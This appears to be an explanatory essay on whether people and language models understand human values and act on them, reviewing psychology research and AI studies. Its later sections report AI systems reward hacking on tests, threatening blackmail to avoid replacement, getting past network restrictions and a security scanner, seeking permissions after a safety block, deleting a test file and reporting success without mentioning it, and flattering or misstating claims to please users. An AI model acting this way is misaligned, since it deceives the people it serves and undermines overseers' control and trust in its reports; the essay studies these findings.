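If people study others mainly because they depend on them, powerful people should study others less. Hall and colleagues cite Snodgrass's 1985 suggestion that bosses and subordinates differ in how accurately they read each other because they differ in how much they want to be accurate. This would be the human counterpart of the dam system that learns less about the residents once they can no longer block it.

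Adam Galinsky and colleagues seemed to confirm the idea in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). They asked some people to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it the right way round for themselves and backwards for anyone facing them.

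*Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project run at many universities, retested an effect of power on perspective-taking from the same paper and did not find it. Even if the forehead test were reliable, it would be weak evidence about knowledge, because it measures which viewpoint comes to mind first. Someone who draws the E backwards can easily say how it looks to others if asked. Recalling an episode of power for a few minutes is also very different from running a company for twenty years. It remains plausible that people with lasting power learn less about those below them, but these experiments don't establish it.

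### People with psychopathy

Students in experiments are rarely indifferent to other people. People with high levels of *psychopathy* come closer to indifference, because the condition involves callousness and a lack of remorse. It also involves impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually assess it with Robert Hare's checklist, which they score from an interview and the person's records.

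An influential 1995 study by James Blair suggested that psychopaths lack moral knowledge. Most people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. Hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade it, whereas talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, and the psychopaths largely failed to make the distinction. But they treated the conventional wrongs as moral ones, which people might also do if they hoped to persuade the staff that they had reformed.

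In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 prisoners that other people had judged half of the acts on a list to be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to identify which ones. This kept prisoners from trying to look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

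This design is a good test of the claim that people can know without caring, because the prisoners had to match other people's judgments, whatever they thought themselves. However, a study of 109 people can easily miss a small deficit. At the usual standard of significance, a study of this size would have about a 55 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 between psychopathy and performance, and a chance of under 20 per cent if the correlation were 0.1.

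Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser drew a bolder conclusion in the title of their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They asked 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people to judge moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. Like the other two groups, the psychopaths thought it less permissible to inflict the harm by direct physical contact than from a distance.

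With only 14 psychopaths, the study can rule out a gross failure of moral judgment but not a subtle one. Its title also claims that these men don't care, but the evidence for that was their diagnosis and history, not anything they did in the experiment. Judging strange dilemmas as most people do is also quite different from knowing what a particular person wants.

Larger reviews suggest that psychopathy involves real but limited impairments. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgment, which does not support the idea of a profound deficit. A 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people with psychopathy were somewhat worse at recognising emotions in faces and voices. Some theories had predicted difficulty only with fear and sadness, but the impairment extended to other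 emotions. Someone who misses signs of distress may know that cruelty is wrong and still not notice that he is being cruel.

Part of the trouble may be that psychopaths don't consider other people's viewpoints unless they have a reason to. Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested this in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018). Prisoners looked at a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls and reported how many dots they could see. People normally take longer if the figure can see a different number, which suggests that they keep track of its view without meaning to. The more psychopathic prisoners showed less of this delay, but they could report what the figure saw when asked to. Counting dots is much easier than understanding someone's wishes, but the experiment separates ability from habit more clearly than the moral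 tests do.

In most of these studies, the prisoners had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. They had also grown up among people who cared about others and had often told them which acts are cruel and why. A psychopath may have just memorised those lessons. That would still count as knowledge for this claim, but it would not show that he could have worked out the same things without teachers.

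Psychopaths do care about some things. They dislike pain and confinement and may resent an insult, so they can draw on their own experience to anticipate how others will react. The clinical evidence therefore counts against the view that an observer must care about other people to know what they value, but it leaves open the narrower suggestion, drawn from McDowell, that the observer must care about something in roughly the way those people do.

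All of these tests compare answers with what people think around the time of the test. Ickes's method uses what someone reports shortly after a conversation, and Aharoni's list uses other people's existing judgments. Someone could do well on both and still not know which residents would, ten years later, regret giving up their meadow. The residents' friends might not know either, but they would have more reason to think about it.

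## What language models know about human values, and whether they act on it

The people in those studies had wants of their own long before researchers asked them about other people's. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of human writing before later training gives it anything much like a goal. Its own goals therefore can't have determined what it first learned about people.

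### What decides what a model learns

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model until it predicts human writing well. In *post-training*, they teach it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like, and they reward it for succeeding at tasks such as programming.

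Suppose a language model runs the dam. Before that, it was trained to predict the next line of letters to newspapers, novels about flooded villages and court judgments on compensation. A model that represents why people mourn the loss of a meadow will predict this text better. In the model of rational inattention, w measured how much an error mattered to the agent's goal. During pretraining, errors about meadows matter in proportion to how often meadows come up in the text, regardless of what meadows contribute to electricity output. The system may therefore have learned about the riverbank festival because the local paper covered it.

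People's goals affect what a language model learns. Writers choose their subjects, and developers choose which writing to train the model on. CNRS News' *AI needs to align with human values* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on German texts from the 1930s, which would produce answers glorifying Hitler. Developers then use human feedback to change such answers.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults, using a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to the categories that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. More capable models differed more from the sample, and each developer's models tended to differ in their own way. This pattern suggests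 that post-training contributed to the differences, but the study couldn't confirm this and used only one human sample.

However, the study measured the models' own verdicts. A model whose verdicts lean liberal might still accurately predict what a conservative would say, as a liberal pollster can. To find out what models know about people, researchers have to ask the models to predict people's answers, or at least compare the models' answers with people's on questions where the models have no reason to take a side.

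### Predicting what people will say

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to get 555 scenarios. They had 555 Americans rate some of these from 0 to 9 for how appropriate the behaviour was, and asked models to estimate the average rating for each.

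GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points. All 555 participants were further from the average. Three models released later in 2025 did better than at least 96 per cent of the participants.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own opinions and weren't trying to predict the average. Suppose half the residents rate a Sunday water release at 3 and half at 7. The average is 5, so every resident is off by 2 points, while a model that answers 5 makes no error. The model can do this without understanding any of the residents better than they understand one another. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is partly a person's estimate of the shared norm, and they suggest that future studies give people the same prediction task. Even with this weakness, the result rules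 out major ignorance of ordinary American manners.

The models also made similar mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, whereas GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and two of the other three models also guessed much too low. The models probably interpreted "reading" as reading a novel, while people had hymns and prayers in mind. Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models' answers would still leave some of the error.

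### New cases and hidden reasons

Familiar scenarios are an easy test because a model may have read many opinions about them. Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. The table shows some average ratings.

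| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | +3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.2 | −1.6 |

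The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.97 or higher on the old versions but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new ones. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. The models did badly on this test, which resembles the one suggested earlier for "high-handed", in which a single detail reverses the verdict.

These models were weak or dated even in 2025, though, and they differed widely. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4, and those of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, by 1.2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would do. GPT-4o-mini could also have known that shaving a man is harmless but overlooked the changed word.

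Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked for a less obvious kind of error. In their scenario, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

People rated the doctor's character 1.2 points higher when the doctor reported the fraud, and every model's rating also rose. But people did not think the doctor who reported it was more eager to help others, whereas the models' ratings of that motive rose by 0.7 to 3.5 points. People were also more inclined to suspect hostility towards a colleague.

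Suppose an engineer at the dam tells a newspaper about illegal water releases. A model with this blind spot could correctly predict that the residents will admire her but miss that some will suspect her of holding a grudge against her manager. It might then wrongly predict that the residents will elect her to their committee. Wu and Dreher tested models from 2024 and 2025 on only one story, but they also cite a comparison across 156 experiments in which models reproduced simple effects more reliably than effects that depended on a combination of conditions.

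Most of this evidence comes from the United States. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work based on the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Large models agreed with people's average preferences but exaggerated them, so that a mild majority preference became an almost fixed rule. Agreement was good when questions were asked in some languages and poor in others, possibly because some languages have much less text to learn from.

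The scoring method can hide gaps in what models know about human values. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier study that found models better than people at recognising moral content. That study treated a strict majority vote among human judges as the right answer, which removed the more ambiguous cases. A model could do well on the remaining cases without knowing much about the questions people disagree on.

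All these studies compare models with opinions that people gave on the spot. None tests whether a model can predict what the residents would think of the reservoir after a year's reflection. Pretraining data includes memoirs, letters and old arguments in which people explain why they changed their minds, so a model could learn from it how reflection changes opinions. But a good score on manners in church is weak evidence that the model has learned this.

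### Stating what people want and doing something else

When earlier programs cheated at their tasks, ignorance of what their designers wanted could explain it. One well-known program that played a boat-racing game had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known how its designers meant it to play. Language models can usually describe what a user wants, so this explanation usually doesn't apply to them.

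*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models on programming and AI research. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that only appeared to do the work. METR then asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

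This behaviour was rare on one set of tasks, at 0.7 per cent of runs, but over 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. On one task it happened in every run. METR knows of only one human tester who did anything similar, although the testers had a financial incentive to score well. (They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of the 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19. The increase could easily be chance, but the request clearly didn't help much. When METR presented the task as helping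 scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs.

In the same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several developers. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that they gave the models harmless business goals in imaginary companies, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes an earlier version of the scenario, in which emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. VentureBeat gives rates of 65 to 96 per cent for such threats by leading models in the later tests.

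A threat like this works only if the engineer wants to keep the affair secret. The model must have represented something he valued, and it used that information against him, much as the dam system uses its information about the anglers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's account, which attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case outside tests at the time.

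By 2026 developers were reporting milder misconduct during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. Its users told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model, and it disguised what it was doing so that the scanner wouldn't react. It stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI stopped using the model until it had better safeguards.

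The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's 2026 safety report on one of its models, describes similar behavior. When a safety filter blocked a request for extra permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get the permissions in a less obvious way. Another time, Anthropic told the model to make some failing tests pass without changing the test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file isn't the same as modifying it, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Such actions were very rare, and most of the examples come from earlier versions of the model.

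### Indifference, neglect or repetition

Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has talked some of them out of taking their medication. They conclude that ChatGPT knows what human ethics recommends but isn't motivated to follow it.

But the system might also care but fail to use what it knows, perhaps because the conversation has become so long that the medical advice no longer influences its replies. Or it might not really understand the matter and repeat advice about medication because people often write it. These explanations lead to different predictions.

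| If the system … | A reminder or time to think should … | Strengthening its internal sign of wrongdoing should … | In unfamiliar cases it should … |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not care | change little | change little | judge correctly |
| fails to use what it knows | improve its conduct | improve its conduct | judge correctly, perhaps after a hint |
| only repeats what people say | help only if the wording is familiar | have no consistent effect | often judge wrongly |

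But an indifferent system might also behave better after a reminder if it took the reminder as a sign that someone was watching.

METR's results are hard to explain by neglect, because the request to use only intended methods came in the same instructions as the task, just before o3 made its plan, and still made no useful difference. Mere repetition doesn't fit well either. A model that had only learned to sound contrite would presumably say "no" whenever someone asked whether its behaviour was acceptable, but on some other tasks o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. It seems to have distinguished between cases, even if it sometimes answered wrongly because it didn't know what the user wanted.

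That leaves indifference as the explanation, though METR notes that a model may treat such tests as a kind of game in which unusual solutions are welcome. The version about real scientific research was meant to rule this out, but METR admits that the model could probably tell it was artificial.

The blackmail tests have the same weakness to a greater degree. A model that reads about an engineer's affair and its own imminent replacement may be continuing the story as a thriller, in which characters usually use such secrets. It would then be repeating a familiar plot rather than anything about the engineer's feelings. But if a model with access to an engineer's real emails did the same, it would still harm him.

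OpenAI's findings at least partly support neglect as the explanation. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and a model trained to remember them behaved well for longer. The researchers in the CNRS News article saw something similar in 2024. They told three chatbots about a wealthy family at a picnic who ask two servants to take turns holding up an awning, then asked how often the servants should switch. Two of the chatbots drew up timetables without noticing any insult to the servants' dignity, even though they added that employees must be treated with respect. In another scenario, about fish left in a freezer during a power cut, the chatbots could explain the danger after several hints.

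Poor memory could explain why OpenAI's model posted its results in the wrong place, but it doesn't explain why the model spent an hour getting past a barrier, which was itself evidence that somebody didn't want it to get through. The model described what it was doing when it evaded the scanner, which suggests that it either saw the scanner as a technical nuisance or understood the scanner's purpose but gave that too little weight to stop.

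### Looking inside the model

A model's written output can't show whether its knowledge of human values was active when it acted, so Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview. It used a method that separates this activity into patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model misbehaved, patterns connected with unsafe or forbidden actions were often active. Anthropic reports the same finding for a later model, Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals.

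An active pattern doesn't prove that the model "knew it was wrong". In the blocked-permissions case, the patterns indicated that the model represented itself as getting round a check, but a second tool, which translates internal activity into short descriptions, suggested that it considered its workaround legitimate.

The more informative experiments changed the patterns. In one case, an early version of Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic weakened the pattern for unsafe and risky code, the model didn't consider the search and went on with the task in ordinary ways. When Anthropic strengthened the pattern, the model often stopped, said that the task was unsafe and refused to continue. (In some other situations, strengthening such a pattern moderately made misconduct more likely, and only a larger increase led to refusal.)

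This is evidence against mere repetition, because the internal sign of danger affected the model's actions as well as its words. Post-training may have taught models to refuse whenever they represent danger internally, as a sceptic could argue, but that would still mean they had learned to act on the concept rather than only repeat it.

The result also counts against complete indifference, because making a fact more prominent shouldn't deter a system that gives it no weight. Other experiments support the same conclusion. When Anthropic had the model resume just before a destructive action, the model was less likely to take that action if it deliberated first. Strengthening patterns linked to a careful, analytical character led to more deliberation and less destruction, while strengthening those linked to a calm, relaxed mood had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that in the case of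 the credentials, the model's drive to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

On this evidence, the model gives some weight to not breaking rules, but too little, and that weight affects its behaviour more when it stops to think. It is less clear that the model values the rules, or the people they protect, as ends in themselves. While it was deleting the test file, the tool that describes its internal activity produced phrases about being penalised for deleting tests. A system that avoids misconduct because a grader might notice is following the rules as a means to something else, like the dam system that spares the fish because of the court.

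The thought of being observed doesn't explain all of the model's good behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that represent being in a test, misconduct increased moderately. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful aims, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. In 465 records of ordinary programming work at Anthropic, the tool found signs that the model suspected a test in only about 0.3 per cent of its turns.

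Anthropic was studying its own model, mostly earlier versions of it, and chose many of the examples because they looked bad. Its two tools are also imperfect, since in the deleted-file case one detected many thoughts about a grader and the other detected none. But these are the only experiments described here that change what a model represents while it is acting, so they distinguish between the explanations better than interviewing the model afterwards would.

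### Whether early understanding makes caring easier to train

If models grasp human values before they have goals, developers may only need to connect the two. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely to work than if models learned the concepts late. As evidence, he notes that fairly basic training with human feedback has produced recognisably human, mostly good behaviour, which carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training. He objects to treating every bad incident as proof that the problem is hard while ignoring the many times models behave well. He adds that when current models do misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing the task.

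Research on models' internal activity supports the first step of this argument. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers used simple methods to read moral categories from that activity. This suggests that models can learn these categories from text without explicit moral teaching. The paper also cites findings of "moral hypocrisy", meaning gaps between the principles a model endorses and its judgments of particular cases.

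The second step, from concept to motive, depends on what developers reward. Anthropic took records of misconduct by Mythos Preview, cut them off just before the bad action and had both the pretrained model and the finished one continue. Much of the misconduct was already present in the pretrained model. Post-training modestly reduced deception and destructive actions, but it increased cheating on tasks and excessive eagerness. Anthropic traced some of the bad behaviour to training data that had rewarded very similar behaviour. (The pretrained model's misconduct is hard to interpret, because the records may already have contained hints of what was coming.)

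An early grasp of what people want therefore makes it easier to train a model either to be honest or to please its graders. Rewarding the model for pleasing them might even affect what it believes, which is a separate question.

METR is less optimistic than Carlsmith about how easily developers can fix this. Developers have a commercial reason to stop models from cheating, yet models from several of them still cheated in 2025. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suspects that its tests look more like the training tasks where models learn to get high scores than the ones where they learn to do what users want. It accepts that training models to do what users want on a wider variety of tasks might be enough.

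If METR is right about the resemblance, a model could give weight to people's wishes in one kind of situation and ignore them in another, even though it has the same knowledge in both. Suppose the dam system's developers reward it for considerate replies to residents' letters and, in separate exercises, for electricity output. It might answer an old man's letter with real understanding of what the meadow means to him, then schedule the flooding without taking that into account.

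## Experiments on whether training or prompting biases a model's beliefs

If the dam system wrongly assures the water board that the residents will accept the flooding, it might be lying, telling the board what it wants to hear, or sincerely mistaken. Its written reasoning may not show which, because a language model can write a plausible argument that omits what determined its answer. To find out whether a goal has distorted a model's beliefs, researchers need an estimate of those beliefs that doesn't depend on what the model says while pursuing the goal.

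### Estimating what a model believes

Asking a model what it believes is the obvious method, but its answers can shift with the wording of the question and the conversation around it, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that models' reported confidence breaks basic rules of probability.

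In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely an event was, such as someone passing an exam, and separately how likely it was not to happen. The two answers should add up to 100%. The total was too high for 14 of the models, by 4 to 17 points on average, and too low for the other two. They also compared models before and after post-training, which lowered the total in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models.

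Cho and Koshiyama's score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism, though they describe a high total as optimism. A model that answers 60 for passing and 50 for failing gets the same score as one that answers 50 and 60, while a model that is consistently far too hopeful, answering 95 and 5, gets a perfect score of zero. A high total means that a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions, which isn't wishful thinking but is a reason to distrust its stated probabilities.

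Researchers can also ask the question in a neutral context, where the model has no reason to distort its answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across several related questions, and larger models pass this check more often. The comparison can detect a lie, but it would miss a bias that training had spread to every context, because the neutral answer would be biased too. It would also miss a belief that changes only while the model is pursuing its goal.

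A third estimate of a model's belief is the probability it gives to "yes" as the first word of its answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that these probabilities depend on the purpose of a text as well as on the facts. In a press release from the dam's owners, "The residents are" is more likely to continue with "delighted" than with "furious", whatever the residents feel.

The most direct method uses a *probe*, a small program trained to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. But a probe may work only on statements like those in its training set, and it may detect a pattern that the model never uses. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a pattern that distinguished true from false across many subjects, but strengthening it made the model's answers slightly worse. Patterns specific to one subject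 influenced its answers more.

So no single measurement is enough. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein think that a belief should be reasonably accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) tests something close to this by inferring one degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. This works well for highly capable models and less well for weaker ones, so beliefs may be easiest to identify in the systems that people worry about most.

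### Political motives without a party

The experiments on people gave participants a motive and checked whether their opinions changed. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four such political studies on ten models. In one of the original studies, Americans read about a 2007 energy law and, in some versions, about which parties supported it. Participants moved towards their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion.

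Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, without asking them to play a particular person, and requested 3,574 responses from each. They then checked whether the versions that raised or lowered people's support had the same effect on the models. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a model and the human participants rank every pair of versions in the same order and −1 if they order every pair oppositely.

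No model had a strong positive correlation with the human pattern. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, so the model and the people agreed on about three quarters of the pairs, excluding ties. Of the 22 correlations that Pate and colleagues could calculate, only three were statistically significant. They couldn't calculate the other 18 because models often declined to give an opinion. Only three models answered often enough in all four studies, and one didn't do so in any.

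These results don't show that the models were impartial, because they concern stated opinions, and a model with a strong bias unlike any human one would also have a low correlation. The models weren't simply following the arguments either. In two of the studies, people's opinions correlated at 0.79 and 0.90 with how strong they found the arguments on each side. The correlations between the models' opinions and their own ratings of the arguments were lower.

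Saloni Dash and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. According to Pate and colleagues, Dash's team gave models traits such as a political affiliation and found that the models then showed motivated reasoning much as people do. Both results can be right. Warning a model that it will have to justify its party affiliation gives it no motive if it has no party, whereas a model playing a loyal Republican or Democrat has a motive to imitate. Human writing contains many examples of how such people argue.

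A model might imitate a partisan's bias without sharing it, as a novelist can write a convincing bigot. It could reproduce the partisan's errors because it has accurate beliefs about partisans. To find out whether it shares the bias, researchers would have to measure what the model itself represents as true while it plays the role.

But personas may not explain the whole difference between the two findings. Pate and colleagues repeated one of their studies, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, with personas that included age, income and party, and the models still didn't match people. Without personas, nearly all the models had supported both technologies in every version of that study, which made any effect of a motive hard to detect. The two teams also used different tasks.

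A prompt such as "you run a dam and must maximise its output" could be ambiguous in the same way. The model might adopt the goal, or it might play the role of a dam manager and imitate a manager's wishful thinking about the neighbours.

### Training on approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied training instead of prompting. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't let the truth influence what he says.

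In their main experiment, a model acted as a shop assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as a vacuum cleaner with a fine-particle filter. The model was given information about each product's features, but the customer could see only the prices. Liang and colleagues varied the information about the cheapest product. They compared models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying the user, and had another language model judge the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

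| What the assistant's table said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training clearly changed the assistant's claims. To see whether it had also changed the assistant's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and used the probability of its first word as an estimate of belief. They calculated a *Bullshit Index*, which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated.

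Suppose the dam system has four plans and estimates the chances that the residents will accept them at 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent. Before training, it tells the board that the residents will accept only the last two. After training, it says they will also accept the first.

| | Chances the system believes, in per cent | Plans it says residents will accept | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10, 30, 70, 90 | Third and fourth | 0.05 |
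| After training, if only its claims change | 10, 30, 70, 90 | First, third and fourth | 0.63 |
| After training, if its belief changes too | 90, 30, 70, 90 | First, third and fourth | 0.06 |

In the shop experiment, the index rose by 0.285, and the models made many more claims that their estimated beliefs counted against. If training had convinced the models of what they were claiming, their beliefs and claims would have moved together and the index would have stayed low. Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

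This is the best evidence in this section that rewarding what a model says can change its assertions without a matching change in its beliefs, though it doesn't rule out some change in belief. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a first word may not fully capture what a model is uncertain about. They also tested only small models that were already dated in 2025.

The experiment also left little room for wishful thinking. When the table shows that a vacuum cleaner lacks a filter, the evidence is nearly conclusive, and in the formula for wishful thinking a desire hardly changes a belief in such cases. Wishful thinking had more room when the table had no entry, and false assurance was also most common in those cases. But the index combines all the cases, so it could hide a modest bias in the uncertain ones. The residents' reaction to losing their meadow is more like a missing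 entry than a clear one.

Training can change a model's beliefs by changing the information it learns from. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that presented a false fact as true. This worked best when the documents stated the fact directly and were consistent with the same imagined world. How realistic the documents looked mattered much less. A dam's owners could similarly implant a false belief in a system by training it on years of their own optimistic reports about the neighbours. The system would then be wrong because of its owners' goals, even if its own goal did not affect how it interpreted the evidence.

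### Flattery and convenient answers

Models that learn to please people often flatter them, a tendency that researchers call *sycophancy*. Ying and colleagues investigated what happens inside a model when it does this. They first asked models science and mathematics questions without any context and treated the answers as the models' real beliefs. Then they asked again, adding a note in which the user claimed to be an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

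Ying and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen honest statement above a dishonest one, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on ordinary truths about facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's subjects but scored only about 0.55 on flattering answers. A probe trained on all these kinds of statements, including flattery, did well.

Post-training seems to be part of the reason. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on flattery in two Llama models before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), however, concludes that post-training generally preserves a model's internal representation of truth. In one Llama model, an internal pattern that researchers found before post-training could still switch the model's verdicts between true and false afterwards. The two findings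 are compatible if post-training leaves the representation of ordinary facts alone and mainly changes how the model represents answers it gives to please someone.

So the flattering model may still represent its answer as false, but in a form that ordinary probes miss. The user may instead have persuaded it. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics is usually right about mathematics, and Levy's account of how people rely on experts would make deference reasonable here. The probe that succeeded might be detecting agreement under pressure rather than falsehood. Ying and colleagues could test this by adding a condition in which the expert's opinion is just as informative but agreeing with it would please nobody.

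Flattery may not be a single process. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types in 948 situations involving social pressure. The types produced such similar text that a program reading only the text identified the right one 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. One type could change what the model believes while another changes only its answer, and a reader would have trouble telling them apart.

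Written reasoning has the same limitation. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as that an expert had chosen B. Sometimes a model switched to B and then wrote an argument for B that never mentioned the hint. A probe could predict the switch from the model's internal activity before the model began writing the argument. The models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, much as people's wishes influence their beliefs more when the evidence is ambiguous.

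Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning because the model seems to argue for an answer it has already settled on. But the model gained nothing from B being true, and the hint was at least weak evidence for B. The probe also doesn't distinguish between believing B and expecting to answer B. Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models produced more self-justifying reasoning when their training conflicted with later instructions, but this again concerns what a model writes.

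A model might have more of a stake in judgments about its own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as graders of text. Eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three did neither. If models generally wanted to think well of themselves, more should have favoured their own work. The test again measured verdicts, which may not match beliefs, so a model that marked itself down might have had a biased belief about its work or just been trained to sound modest.

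### Beliefs about what people want

These experiments mostly concern products, science questions and political opinions. The closest to human values is Ying and colleagues' set of 4,000 short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information. Probes for factual truth also worked on these descriptions, so models seem to represent widely accepted moral judgments in a similar way to facts. But the test covered conventional morality, not what particular people want, and the models had no goal that favoured a wrong answer.

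Flattery is some evidence that a model represents a person's wishes. To please a customer, a model has to represent what she wants to hear, and Liang and colleagues' assistant chose its false claim based on the customer's wish for a filter. But this only requires representing her immediate reaction, not what she would want after careful thought.

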